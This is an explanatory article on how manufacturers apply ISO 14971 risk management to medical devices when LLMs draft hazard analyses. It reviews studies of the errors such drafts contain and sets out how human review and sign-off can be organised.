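# Human review of AI-assisted risk analysis for medical devices under ISO 14971

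## How ISO 14971 risk management works and where AI tools enter it

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It describes how a manufacturer identifies the ways a device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, reduces the risks that are too great, and monitors the device once it is on sale. Manufacturers now give part of the written work to AI tools, mostly large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a prompt. In AI-assisted risk analysis, the tool drafts or updates entries such as hazards, causes and risk scores. Human-in-the-loop review requires a qualified person to decide on these entries before anyone uses them. The reviewer should check each entry according to how it is used in the process.

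The current edition of ISO 14971 is the third, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). It applies to all medical devices, including software and laboratory tests. For *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* (2026), Luxardo, Tase and colleagues searched the publications of regulators and standards bodies and found no other document that explicitly described a structured process for managing device risk. The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so two manufacturers of similar devices can judge the same risk differently and both conform.

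### The plan and the risk analysis

Work starts with a risk management plan for the particular device. The plan sets out the scope of the work, who is responsible for it, how it will be reviewed and the criteria for risk acceptability. It also covers how the manufacturer will judge all the remaining risks together, how it will verify its safety measures, and what information it will collect after launch. Manufacturers base the criteria on a policy set by top management. The companion guidance, ISO's *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* (2020), advises them to settle the criteria before the assessment begins, because the results could otherwise influence the choice.

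Everything the process produces goes into the risk management file, which ISO 14971 requires for each device. The records do not have to be in a single folder, but they must let a reader trace each hazard through the analysis, the evaluation, the measures taken and the remaining risk.

Risk analysis has four parts. For a mains-powered infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, the manufacturer first describes the intended use: the medical purpose, patients, users, place of use and operating principle. It also describes the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can bring about, such as reusing a single-use infusion line. Next, it identifies the characteristics that affect safety, which for the pump include the accuracy of the flow rate and the presence of fluid near live parts. The ISO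 guidance has a long list of questions for identifying these characteristics and warns against using it as a checklist.

The third part is identifying hazards and hazardous situations. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the mains voltage inside the pump. The voltage can cause harm only if a sequence of events leads to a hazardous situation, a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard. Suppose saline seeps through a worn seal and connects a live part to the metal housing, and a nurse then touches the housing. The seepage is part of the sequence of events, the contact with the live housing is the hazardous situation, and the electric shock is the harm.

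A hazardous situation can arise without a fault. ISO gives the example of an automated external defibrillator, which shocks the patient as part of its normal operation. Manufacturers confuse hazards with causes. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that wrong information on a display cannot injure anyone directly, so it is one cause in a chain that can lead to a hazard. A draft that lists "software error" as a hazard contains the same mistake, and someone still has to work out whom the error could hurt and how.

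### P1, P2 and the decision on acceptability

The last part of the analysis is risk estimation. Risk, in ISO 14971, is the combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm. Analysts often split the probability of harm, P, into two factors. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm, so that

P = P1 × P2

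van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, calls this split helpful but not mandatory. The table applies it to the pump. The numbers are invented for illustration and count probability per use.

| Harm from touching the live housing | P1 | P2 | P = P1 × P2 | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful shock, no lasting injury | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 | Minor |
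| Cardiac arrest and death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000,000 | Fatal |

P1 is the same in both rows because the hazardous situation is the same. P2 differs because, in this example, most people who receive such a shock survive. Van Vroonhoven advises treating the two outcomes as separate risks. An analysis of the worst case alone can miss a milder harm that is the greater risk because it is much more probable.

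In risk evaluation, the manufacturer then compares each estimate with the criteria in the plan. Many manufacturers use a risk chart, a grid of severity against probability divided into zones for negligible risks, risks that call for a search for further reduction, and unacceptable risks. Suppose the plan defines "improbable" as less than 1 in 1,000,000 uses and "remote" as anything from there up to 1 in 10,000. Under these definitions, the minor shock is remote and the fatal one is improbable. One manufacturer might put a fatal but improbable harm in the middle zone, while a stricter one might call it unacceptable. The criteria also include applicable regulations and standards, and some regulations require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the guidance allows criteria based on severity alone.

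Checking the arithmetic is easy but does little to catch a bad estimate. If the true P1 were 1 in 1,000, the probability of the fatal harm would be 1 in 50,000. The harm would move from "improbable" to "remote", which could make further measures compulsory. A reviewer is more likely to catch such an error by checking the evidence for P1, such as test results or complaints about similar pumps.

### Risk control, release and use

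If the criteria class a risk as acceptable, the estimate stands as the residual risk, the risk that remains once risk controls are in place. Otherwise risk control is mandatory. A risk control is a measure that reduces a risk or keeps it within a set level, and the standard has an order of preference among the options:

1. Inherently safe design and manufacture. The pump could run from a low-voltage supply, so that the housing never contains a dangerous voltage.
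2. Protective measures in the device or in the manufacturing process. The pump could have an earthed housing and a circuit that cuts the power when current leaks.
3. Information for safety and, where appropriate, training. The instructions could warn users not to operate a pump with a damaged seal.

The third option depends on what users do with the information. In an example in the ISO guidance, a usability evaluation of a single-use device showed that users understood the warning against reuse, but some were still likely to reuse the device. A draft that addresses a serious hazard with a warning label may be correct but omit two better options.

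For each control, the manufacturer must separately verify that the device or process contains it and that it works. The manufacturer then estimates the residual risk and compares it with the criteria again. If the risk is still too high and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the risk against the benefits of using the device. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, narrow its intended use or abandon the device. The manufacturer must also check whether the controls introduce new risks. For example, a cut-off circuit that protects the nurse can stop an infusion the patient needs.

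Many analysis tables have a column for the risk before controls, and a drafting tool will readily fill it in. But Van Vroonhoven advises against estimating this risk when a control is always part of the design, because the device without it is only theoretical. An estimate with the control in place is then sufficient.

Once every individual risk has passed evaluation, the manufacturer weighs the overall residual risk, meaning all the remaining risks together, against the benefits of the intended use. Several small risks can add up to a large one. The manufacturer should also check any control that serves two risks, since its failure would expose people to both. The manufacturer must tell users about significant residual risks by describing what may still happen, such as reddened skin after radiotherapy. This disclosure differs from information for safety, which consists of instructions on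 what to do or avoid. The two look alike on the page, but only information for safety counts as a risk control.

Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer reviews whether it has carried out the risk management plan, whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, and whether it has the means to collect information from the field. It records the results in the risk management report, which people with the appropriate authority sign. This review covers the process as a whole and does not replace human-in-the-loop review of an AI draft, which has to happen much earlier, while the entries are still proposals.

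Risk management continues for as long as the device is in production or use. The manufacturer actively gathers complaints, adverse event reports, news of similar products and new standards. It checks whether a hazard has gone unrecognised, a risk is no longer acceptable, the benefits no longer outweigh the overall residual risk, or the state of the art has changed. If any of these is true, the manufacturer reviews the risk management file. Risk analysis therefore has to be repeated, and much of the appeal of AI tools is in helping to update it.

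### Where AI tools draft, and how

ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer choose the analysis technique. According to *Open ventilator evaluation framework*, a synthesis of ventilator requirements from four countries, this is because suitable techniques depend heavily on the device and its use. A common choice is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways parts or steps can fail, with causes, effects and scores. One row for the pump might record that a seal wears out, fluid enters the housing and the housing becomes live. Because each row starts from a failure, FMEA is poor at finding harm from a device that works as designed, such as harm from the defibrillator's shock. Its scores, which commonly rate severity, occurrence and detectability, also need converting, because the occurrence of a worn seal is not the probability that someone is hurt. A completed FMEA table can therefore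 contribute to an ISO 14971 analysis but does not replace it.

Researchers on AI drafting have nonetheless studied FMEA more than any other method. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, classified 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on LLMs in safety engineering, and FMEA was the subject of 29 of them. The drafts in this literature fall mainly into these steps of the process:

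- In risk analysis, tools propose hazards, hazardous situations, failure modes, chains of causes and foreseeable misuse. Some also propose scores for severity and occurrence.
- In risk control, they propose measures, the safety requirements that follow from them and ideas for verification.
- In review, a model can act as critic and raise doubts about a safety claim that someone else has written.
- After a design change or a complaint, a tool can look up the affected entries and suggest new wording.

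Each such proposal is a candidate item, an entry that no person has yet decided on. The acceptability criteria and the final judgement that a device is safe are separate from these proposals. Gangopadhyay and colleagues leave the final judgement to qualified experts.

The tools differ in what information the model is given. The simplest method is plain prompting, the main technique in 38 of the 90 papers, in which an engineer describes the device and asks for something such as a list of its hazards. The model then has only that description and what it learned in training, which is unlikely to include the company's complaint files or test reports. The drafts can be useful for early ideas, but the studies also report generic entries and missed rare hazards.

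Retrieval, the main technique in 15 papers, searches a store of documents for passages related to the question and gives them to the model with the prompt. For FMEA, retrieval was already more common than plain prompting, with eight papers against five. The reviewer can read the retrieved passage if the tool keeps the link between it and the entry, but still has to judge whether the passage supports the entry and comes from the current version of the document.

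Eight papers used knowledge graphs, which store components, failures, hazards and controls as points joined by named relations. A reviewer can see that the graph connects "worn seal" to "live housing" and ask whether that connection is right, which is harder with a paragraph of text. Another three used fine-tuned models, which are trained further on examples of the task. The remaining 26 discussed ideas without a full implementation.

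Newer systems run several models, or several calls to one model, in sequence. One step extracts hazards, the next turns them into scenarios, another derives safety requirements, and sometimes a second model critiques the first model's output. The review did not count these systems separately because it sorted each paper by its dominant technique. If the first step misses a hazard, later steps will produce no scenario or requirement for it, and the finished output can still look consistent to a reviewer.

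These counts describe research and are a weak guide to what manufacturers do. Gangopadhyay and colleagues do not claim a full systematic review, and they cite only three works that deal directly with the safety analysis of medical devices. Their infusion pump example shows how an AI tool could draft items for a live risk management file. In the example, a software change alters how the pump detects a blocked line and when it sounds the alarm. The tool retrieves the related requirements, earlier FMEA rows, alarm tests and complaints, then proposes a candidate item stating that a delayed alarm may let under-infusion continue without a timely clinical response. It also records the assumption that staff rely on the alarm as their main signal, and flags the item as a possible duplicate. The expert edits the item and merges it with the existing entry, because the software change has added a new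 causal path to a known situation. The tool is still a design, which the team plans to build and test.

### Devices that contain machine learning

ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification published in June 2026, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that contain machine learning, such as software that learned from past images to find tumours (ISO, 2026). It covers the risks such a device poses to patients and users, for instance when its training data do not represent the people it will serve. It is not a guide to drafting a risk analysis with AI. It adds no new process and does not extend the standard's requirements.

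The specification's published scope excludes devices that employ LLMs or generative AI. This exclusion came late and does not appear in the scope of ISO's final draft of August 2025. NSF's commentary *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because LLMs are machine learning models under the specification's own definitions. Makers of hybrid devices will have to decide for themselves where the exclusion applies and justify that decision in their risk files.

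The exclusion concerns what is inside the device, so it neither forbids nor permits using an LLM to write the hazard list. An ordinary infusion pump with an LLM-drafted hazard list is outside the specification because the pump contains no machine learning. If the same pump had a machine learning function to predict blockages, but contained no LLM or other generative AI, the specification would help the manufacturer analyse that function. The reviewer would still have to look elsewhere for guidance on checking the LLM-drafted hazard list.

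## What AI-generated risk analyses get right and wrong

LLMs quickly produce plausible candidate items for a risk analysis, including some that experienced teams have overlooked. They also produce items that are wrong, repeated or unsupported, and they leave things out. Few studies have measured how often each of these happens, and hardly any of those concern medical devices, so the rates are much less certain.

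Research on the question is recent. Diemert and Weber's *Can large language models assist in hazard analysis?*, from 2023, is among the earlier papers that Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite. Many of the 90 papers in their review still test whether a model can produce a usable list of hazards or failure modes at all. They found reports of generic entries, missed rare hazards, duplicates, unstated assumptions, weak risk controls and trouble keeping to a structured format, but they did not count how often each occurs. They also doubt the tests, because many studies use public examples that may have been in the model's training data. A good result on these is weak evidence of how the model would perform on an unreleased pump. Standard measures of text similarity compare only wording, so they cannot show whether a hazard is real.

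Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite three works that deal directly with medical devices. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on an automated tool for planning radiotherapy. In *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that advises radiotherapy staff on failure modes. Both teams followed TG-100, a guide to FMEA in radiotherapy from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, rather than ISO 14971. In an article in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Risk Management*, a collection from the journal *Risk Management and Healthcare Policy*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to build a knowledge graph of standards and device risks. Gangopadhyay and colleagues think such graphs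 may make it easier to trace a generated item back to its source.

### What the models added to an expert analysis

Nair and colleagues studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool that outlines structures on a patient's CT scan and plans the radiation treatment. Two earlier expert analyses had listed 68 and 290 failure modes for the tool, and the team wanted to know whether LLMs could find any that the experts had missed. The team included three medical physicists, three software developers and some quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the tool. Each member chose one of four models (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning or OSS-120B) and prompted it in their own way. One gave the model the user manual.

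The models produced 190 candidate items between them. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant to the workflow and set aside 67 as duplicates. The remaining 79, about 42% of the total, were failure modes missing from the earlier analyses.

Most of the 79 new failure modes were minor. In this kind of FMEA, each failure mode is scored from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence and for how hard it is to detect, and the product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN). The experts' average RPN for the new failure modes was 36, and only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, found an average of 91 for the same tool before they added a dedicated quality assurance programme. They were a different team and looked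 at one type of cervical cancer plan, so the lower average for the new failure modes is only a rough sign that experts had already found the more serious ones.

The three exceptions all concerned who was responsible for checking. The highest-scoring was "QA step bypassed", in which the user assumes the software has already done the quality checks. It scored 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which multiply to 360. Two groups of users in South Africa found the risk plausible, though they said physicists and oncologists in their centres already had defined checks to carry out.

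It is debatable how new this failure mode was, because one of the earlier analyses contained "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count theirs separately because they attribute the earlier failure to too much trust in the automated plan and the new one to confusion about whose job the check was. These causes are similar, and another team might have merged the two rows and reported a smaller number.

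A larger limit is that Nair and colleagues removed the failure modes that experts had already found without reporting how many of them the models had reproduced. Their study is good evidence that LLMs can add to a thorough expert list. It is much weaker evidence about the more likely situation for a new device, where a manufacturer starts from an AI draft and has no expert list to compare it with.

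Work in other industries also supports using LLMs for additional ideas. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) found that ChatGPT suggested extra scenarios and edge cases for industrial machines. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which tested ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system, makes the most optimistic claim. It concludes that ChatGPT could outperform human experts with careful design, but may be inadequate without human intervention because it is unreliable.

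### Six kinds of error

Anyone who reads a draft carefully can see some of its errors, but a reviewer can find others only by opening another document or doing some analysis without the draft. The table groups errors by how they can be found, with invented examples for the infusion pump.

| Kind of error | Example | Visible in the draft? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | "Line blocked" and "tubing occluded" are separate rows with the same cause and harm | Yes | Compare the rows |
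| Generic control | "Train users" is the only measure against electric shock | Yes, but the better control is not | Look for a design or protective measure |
| Broken causal chain | A worn seal leads straight to cardiac arrest | Gaps are visible, false links often are not | Trace each step through the design |
| Unsupported claim | A row cites a test report that does not contain the stated result | No | Open the report |
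| Unfounded score | "Occurrence: 2" appears without data | A lack of reasons is visible, a wrong number is not | Compare it with test or complaint data |
| Missing item | No row covers a nurse entering the wrong dose | No | Search other sources or analyse the device without the draft |

A wrong item is a candidate item that is false, unsupported, misclassified or mis-scored. A missing item is a hazard, hazardous situation, cause or control that belongs in the analysis but is not in the draft. A reviewer can find every wrong item in a table and still approve an analysis that omits a serious hazard.

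### Duplicates, irrelevant entries and generic controls

In the radiotherapy planning study, 35% of the candidate items were duplicates. The team had pooled the output of several people and models, so a single draft may contain fewer. People produce duplicates too. Sarchosoglou and colleagues combined ten human-made analyses into one database and reduced 728 failure modes to 419 unique entries.

Duplicate rows for the same situation can carry different scores, and someone may later update one and forget the other. But if two similar rows describe different causes, deleting one removes a path to harm that may need its own control. The reviewer has to compare causes as well as titles before merging rows.

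Someone who knows the device can usually reject irrelevant entries easily. Nair and colleagues, for example, rejected a failure involving MRI scans because the planning tool does not support them. They also rejected "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as too vague or implausible. That was reasonable given the wording, but the entry is similar to the unclear responsibilities that topped their final list. It may be worth considering what a vague entry could mean for the device before rejecting it.

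The problem with generic controls is that a draft may offer them in place of better ones. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same piping diagram of an industrial process and asked for a complete hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts go through a process and ask what would happen if a quantity such as flow or pressure departed from its intended value. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedural. For a medical device, such measures come last in the ISO 14971 order of preference.

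The radiotherapy chatbot also favoured procedures. When asked how to prevent staff from failing to report a patient's pacemaker, it suggested standard intake forms, a checklist, an alert in the medical record, better communication and training. These are sensible measures for a hospital, which cannot redesign its equipment. If a manufacturer's analysis lists only procedures in the controls column, the reviewer should ask what the engineers could change.

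### Unsupported claims

Sarchosoglou and colleagues tried to prevent invented content by giving their GPT-4o-based chatbot access to TG-100 and a curated set of guidelines and incident reports, and instructing it to prioritize TG-100. They refined the instructions using about 20 trial prompts, then selected seven cases for formal evaluation. In four they asked for ways to reduce a risk, and in three they asked about incidents.

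The researchers rated all seven answers partially correct, with hallucinations (content the model had made up). The suggested measures were clinically plausible and broadly in line with safety guidance. Most of the mistakes were in references to guideline sections and in embellished details of incidents. In the pacemaker answer, for example, the measures were sound, but the TG-100 sections cited for them were wrong or too specific.

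A reviewer who knows radiotherapy would agree with the advice and might see no reason to look up the reference. In a risk management file, however, the reference may be the only evidence that a control is recognised practice or that a test confirmed its effect. If the reference is false, the entry has no support, even if it is correct. Reviewers therefore need to judge the statement and its source separately.

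The chatbot's own developers tested it on seven prompts, which is too few to estimate an error rate. But the test shows that a model can cite sources inaccurately even when it is given the right documents.

Users still liked the toolkit. In a survey of 51 radiotherapy professionals from 11 European countries, most with more than ten years' experience, the median rating for the chatbot's effectiveness was 4 out of 5. Some respondents requested better support for checking answers against the guidelines. The survey collected opinions and did not measure whether people noticed errors, so a manufacturer should not take user satisfaction as evidence that a drafting tool is accurate.

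### Broken causal chains

A draft can have the right starting point and the right conclusion but lack the steps between them. The clearest figures come from *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), in which an LLM wrote reports on engine faults that another program had diagnosed from sensor data. The reports scored above 0.94 for consistency with the diagnosis and above 0.90 for consistency with the sensor evidence. But they covered only 0.343 of the expected causal chains when the prompt contained no FMEA knowledge. Adding that knowledge raised coverage to 0.706.

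Writing a diagnostic report is a different task from drafting a risk analysis, and the researchers used automated scoring, so these numbers do not transfer directly, but the pattern is still useful to know. If the pump draft goes straight from "worn seal" to "cardiac arrest", nobody can estimate P1, because the hazardous situation is missing from the row. It is also impossible to tell where an earthed housing or a cut-off circuit would interrupt the sequence.

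False steps are harder to spot than missing ones, which a careful reader can notice. In the HAZOP study, Lee and colleagues compared each model's worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% on F1, a measure of similarity, but the researchers judged only 19% to 37% of the scenarios valid based on their meaning. An invalid scenario could have the right vocabulary and layout and still describe something that does not follow from the diagram.

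A reviewer who compares a draft with past files for style and completeness would repeat the similarity test, which these worksheets passed. To check the chain of events, the reviewer has to follow it through the actual design, for example by finding out whether fluid from this seal could reach a live part and whether the housing is metal.

### Unfounded scores

Nair and colleagues had both the models and the experts score the 79 new failure modes. The experts agreed on their scores as a group, without looking at the models' scores during the discussion.

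| Average score | LLMs | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models' average RPN was about three times the experts'. Part of this gap comes from the method. When overlapping entries in participants' lists had different RPNs, the team kept the higher one, which raised the models' average. Participants also used different scoring prompts.

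The models scored the risks too high and also ranked them in a different order from the experts. The team could have corrected uniformly high scores by adjusting the scale, but that would not have corrected the order. The concordance index, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, was 0.53. Full agreement would give 1, and two unrelated rankings would give about 0.5. Nair and colleagues call this "only modest agreement", but it seems weaker than that. A manufacturer who used the models' ranking to decide what to work on first would have chosen largely different priorities from the experts.

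The experts' scores are also judgements, so the comparison cannot prove that the experts were right each time, but it does mean that someone has to give reasons for a score. Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that a score without recorded assumptions can mislead reviewers, and they treat all generated scores as proposals.

Internal consistency does not show that risk scores are justified. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) asked five models to list and rank ten risks of using AI in procedures on the lungs and airways. Each model also scored impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, without a definition of the numbers. Within each list, the ranking closely followed the product of the two scores, with correlations between −0.86 and −0.93 (negative because rank 1 is the highest). A reviewer checking the lists for contradictions would have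 found them orderly, but the scores had no connection to how often anyone had been harmed.

### Missing items

Marchi and Corbetta's study also best shows what a single draft can omit, although it concerns the risks of AI in a medical specialty rather than those of a particular device. They sorted the 50 resulting risks into eight broad areas. All five models covered five of the areas, and four models covered each of the other three. Claude's list omitted cybersecurity and the burden of alerts and extra work, and DeepSeek's omitted systems becoming less reliable over time.

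The limit of ten items explains some of this, since a model may have ranked an area eleventh. The models can also give different answers when someone repeats the prompt. Either way, someone reading only Claude's list would have seen ten complete, correctly formatted risks and no sign that cybersecurity was missing, although the other models gave that area the highest average impact.

Using several models would have filled these gaps but not others. Marchi and Corbetta name further subjects that did not appear as separate areas in any list, including informed consent and patients' own use of chatbots before or after a procedure. Models from different companies were probably trained on much of the same text, so they can have the same gaps, and agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

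A model can also list a risk but rank it too low to receive attention. All five models mentioned deskilling, the loss of clinicians' skills through reliance on AI, but none ranked it above third. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 118 specialists had made it their top research priority. The comparison is loose because the survey asked about deskilling by name, while the models had to produce their own lists. Marchi and Corbetta suggest that models may undervalue risks that people learn about mainly through practice.

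To measure what a draft omits, Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose comparing it with an expert reference analysis and calculating coverage, the share of the reference's items that the tool also finds. They caution that the reference may itself be incomplete. Even so, coverage can reveal omissions that a count of accepted items cannot, since a draft with 100 correct rows may still lack the most important one.

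### Expert correction and the age of the models

The best results come from a study in which an expert corrected the output. Iyenghar used ChatGPT for risk analyses of motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses under ISO 12100, the machinery safety standard. After rounds of expert feedback, the analyses fully matched the reference answers in all four cases. Ratings averaged 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.95 for saving time.

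These figures describe the results after an expert corrected the model's draft. They suggest that an expert can steer a draft to the right result, but they do not show how many errors would remain if the expert had no reference answer to compare it with. Reviewers normally have no such answer. The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Iyenghar compares this to output that looks correct without real problem-solving. Feedback from someone who knows the answer could similarly raise the final agreement.

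Most of the tested models are also old. Sarchosoglou and colleagues used GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and models from the Llama and Gemini families. Iyenghar submitted the machinery paper in December 2024. Nair and colleagues used models from 2025 but also ChatGPT-4. Of these studies, only Marchi and Corbetta's used models that were current in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also included the older DeepSeek-R1.

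Manufacturers therefore cannot assume that these error rates apply to a tool they buy today. A newer model may well invent fewer citations and produce a higher share of valid scenarios than the 19% to 37% in the HAZOP study, but none of these studies repeated its test on newer models. Only Marchi and Corbetta used current models, and they did not check whether the individual risks were correct, so their study does not provide an updated error rate.

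Some errors depend more on the information people give the model than on the model itself. If the only evidence that a pump's seal leaks is in a complaint file the model never receives, a better model has no more basis for estimating P1 than an older one. It may suggest a leak as a general possibility, but it has no evidence that this pump has one.

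## Deciding what the review must achieve and which decisions stay with people

Besides finding the errors in an AI draft, a review has to settle questions that have nothing to do with errors, such as whether a risk is worth taking. The review of an AI-assisted risk analysis has five aims:

1. to remove wrong items
2. to find missing items
3. to judge whether the risks are acceptable
4. to keep a named person responsible for each decision
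5. to leave a trail that others can check.

The phrase "human in the loop" makes these differences easy to miss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it partly to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises a consequential action. The two jobs can need different people. An engineer may find every bad row in the infusion pump analysis but have no authority to accept the risk of a fatal shock, while the director with that authority may not know whether saline can reach a live part.

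### Why one approval at the end is not enough

Suppose a manufacturer generates the pump analysis, designs the pump around it, and then gives the finished table to a quality manager to sign. The manager sees the rows but not the device description that someone typed into the tool or the complaint files that the tool never received. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people at different positions in a process see different information, so someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. A reviewer who checks only the details may also not notice that the plan covered the wrong device.

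A late approval also limits what the reviewer can change. If the manager realises that a low-voltage supply would have removed the shock hazard, the manufacturer now faces a redesign and will be tempted to add a warning label instead. The same paper describes asking for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". A manager asked to approve a release can still refuse, but refusing becomes more expensive as the project goes on.

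*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for a person to reduce risk by overseeing a system: power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the risk and how to reduce it, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the task. A manager given one afternoon to review 200 rows of a risk analysis lacks the knowledge and perhaps the power. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. Both papers are conceptual and do not measure how well real reviews work, but their conditions are easy to apply. A manufacturer could start by checking whether the person who signs off has ever sent an analysis back.

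### Who decides at each stage

The table assigns the review's aims to five stages. Responsibility and the audit trail apply to every stage, because it is hard to reconstruct months later who made a decision and why.

| Stage | Main aim | People decide | The AI tool may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Set the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk | Top management sets the policy; the project team settles intended use, scope and criteria | Ask questions and point out gaps or contradictions |
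| Each item | Remove wrong items | A qualified engineer or clinician accepts, rejects, edits, merges or splits it | Draft the item, link it to sources, flag duplicates and weak support |
| Whole set | Find missing items | A team from several disciplines decides whether the search has gone far enough | Compare the set with complaints and earlier files, propose additions |
| Residual risk | Judge acceptability | People with assigned authority accept or refuse the risks | Collect evidence, check arithmetic, argue against acceptance |
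| After a change or complaint | Repeat the earlier aims for whatever the change affects | The person responsible for the file decides what to reopen, and reviewers approve it again | Look up affected entries and draft updates |

One person can have several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the same point about human oversight in general. In a small company, this overlap may be unavoidable. The stages still need separate time, because a reviewer who is correcting existing entries is not searching for hazards missing from the analysis.

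Decisions made before generation limit what the later stages can find. If the prompt describes the pump as a hospital device but the manufacturer also plans to sell it for home use, the draft may well have no row for a child pressing the buttons. Checking the rows one by one would not reveal the gap. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool that expands a short description of the system and has engineers review the result before it proposes hazards. In a limited manufacturing test, the tool produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary LLM and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but the list was still less complete than one from experts alone.

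Top management sets the policy behind the criteria for acceptable risk. It must also give the people doing the work enough training, tools and time, according to *Medical device risk management by ISO 14971* from BSI, the British standards body. An AI tool can usefully check whether the plan's probability categories overlap, but it should not set the threshold for unacceptable risk.

At the item stage, no entry should go into the file without a person's approval. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which experts review, classify and accept every generated scenario before it enters any record used for certification. The reviewers of a pump analysis cannot give every row equal attention, however. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) advises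 life scientists to match their checking to how verifiable an output is, how much the checker knows, and how serious an error would be. In risk analysis, a person has to decide how closely to check each row. If this were based on the tool's own severity scores, a fatal harm mis-scored as minor would get only a light check.

Software can do some of the checking first. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an LLM tool for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. The tool runs eight automatic checks, for example for vague wording and unverified standards. While errors remain, the tool does not produce a PDF or send an email unless the engineer writes a justification, which it stores word for word. The engineer can always open the working copy to fix them. The checks cover wording and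 structure, so an item can pass them all and still be false.

The reviewer also remains responsible for checking the sources. Westergård (2025), in *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant*, tested an assistant on a software company's list of business risks, with people approving every change. The assistant cited a European report to support a point about customer relationships, but the report did not discuss them. Participants and the author noticed such citations during review, but the study cannot show how many others they missed.

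Finding missing items requires a search across the whole set. Tetteh and colleagues' tool helps by creating four slots for every control action in the system, one for each type of unsafe action. The LLM must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The resulting grid is complete only for the people and components that the LLM listed in an earlier, unconstrained step. If that list omits a relative who looks after the pump at home, the grid has no slots for the relative's mistakes. The team therefore has to check the list for omissions as well.

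BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* says the method for judging overall residual risk can include a cross-functional team of experts who know how people use the device. The criteria can differ from those for individual risks, so the overall residual risk may be unacceptable even if every individual risk in the table passes.

After a design change or complaint, the tool finds only the entries its links and search can reach. Someone who understands the change has to ask what else it could affect, and reviewers then have to approve the updated entries again.

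### What a review leaves behind

An invented example shows why manufacturers should plan separately for wrong and missing items. An AI draft of the pump analysis has 200 items, 20 of them wrong, and omits another 15 that it should include. The first reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of these errors the reviewer finds, is 60% for wrong items and 20% for missing ones.

Wrong items left: 20 × (1 − 0.6) = 8

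Missing items left: 15 × (1 − 0.2) = 12

The manufacturer then adds a second reviewer. If this person works independently with the same catch rates, about 3 wrong items remain (8 × 0.4 = 3.2). But if the second reviewer sees the first approval and defers to it, the catch rate for wrong items might fall to 20%, leaving about 6 (8 × 0.8 = 6.4).

| | Wrong items left | Missing items left |
|---|---|---|
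| AI draft | 20 | 15 |
| After the first reviewer | 8 | 12 |
| After an independent second reviewer | About 3 | About 10 |
| After a second reviewer who defers | About 6 | 10 to 12, depending on how hard they search |

Adding more reviewers of the same kind is an inefficient way to find missing items. If each reviewer finds 20% of them, it would take eight independent reviewers to reduce the number still missing from 15 to below three. An analyst who works without the draft might find many more than one reviewer would, although the items the tool missed may also be harder than average for people to find.

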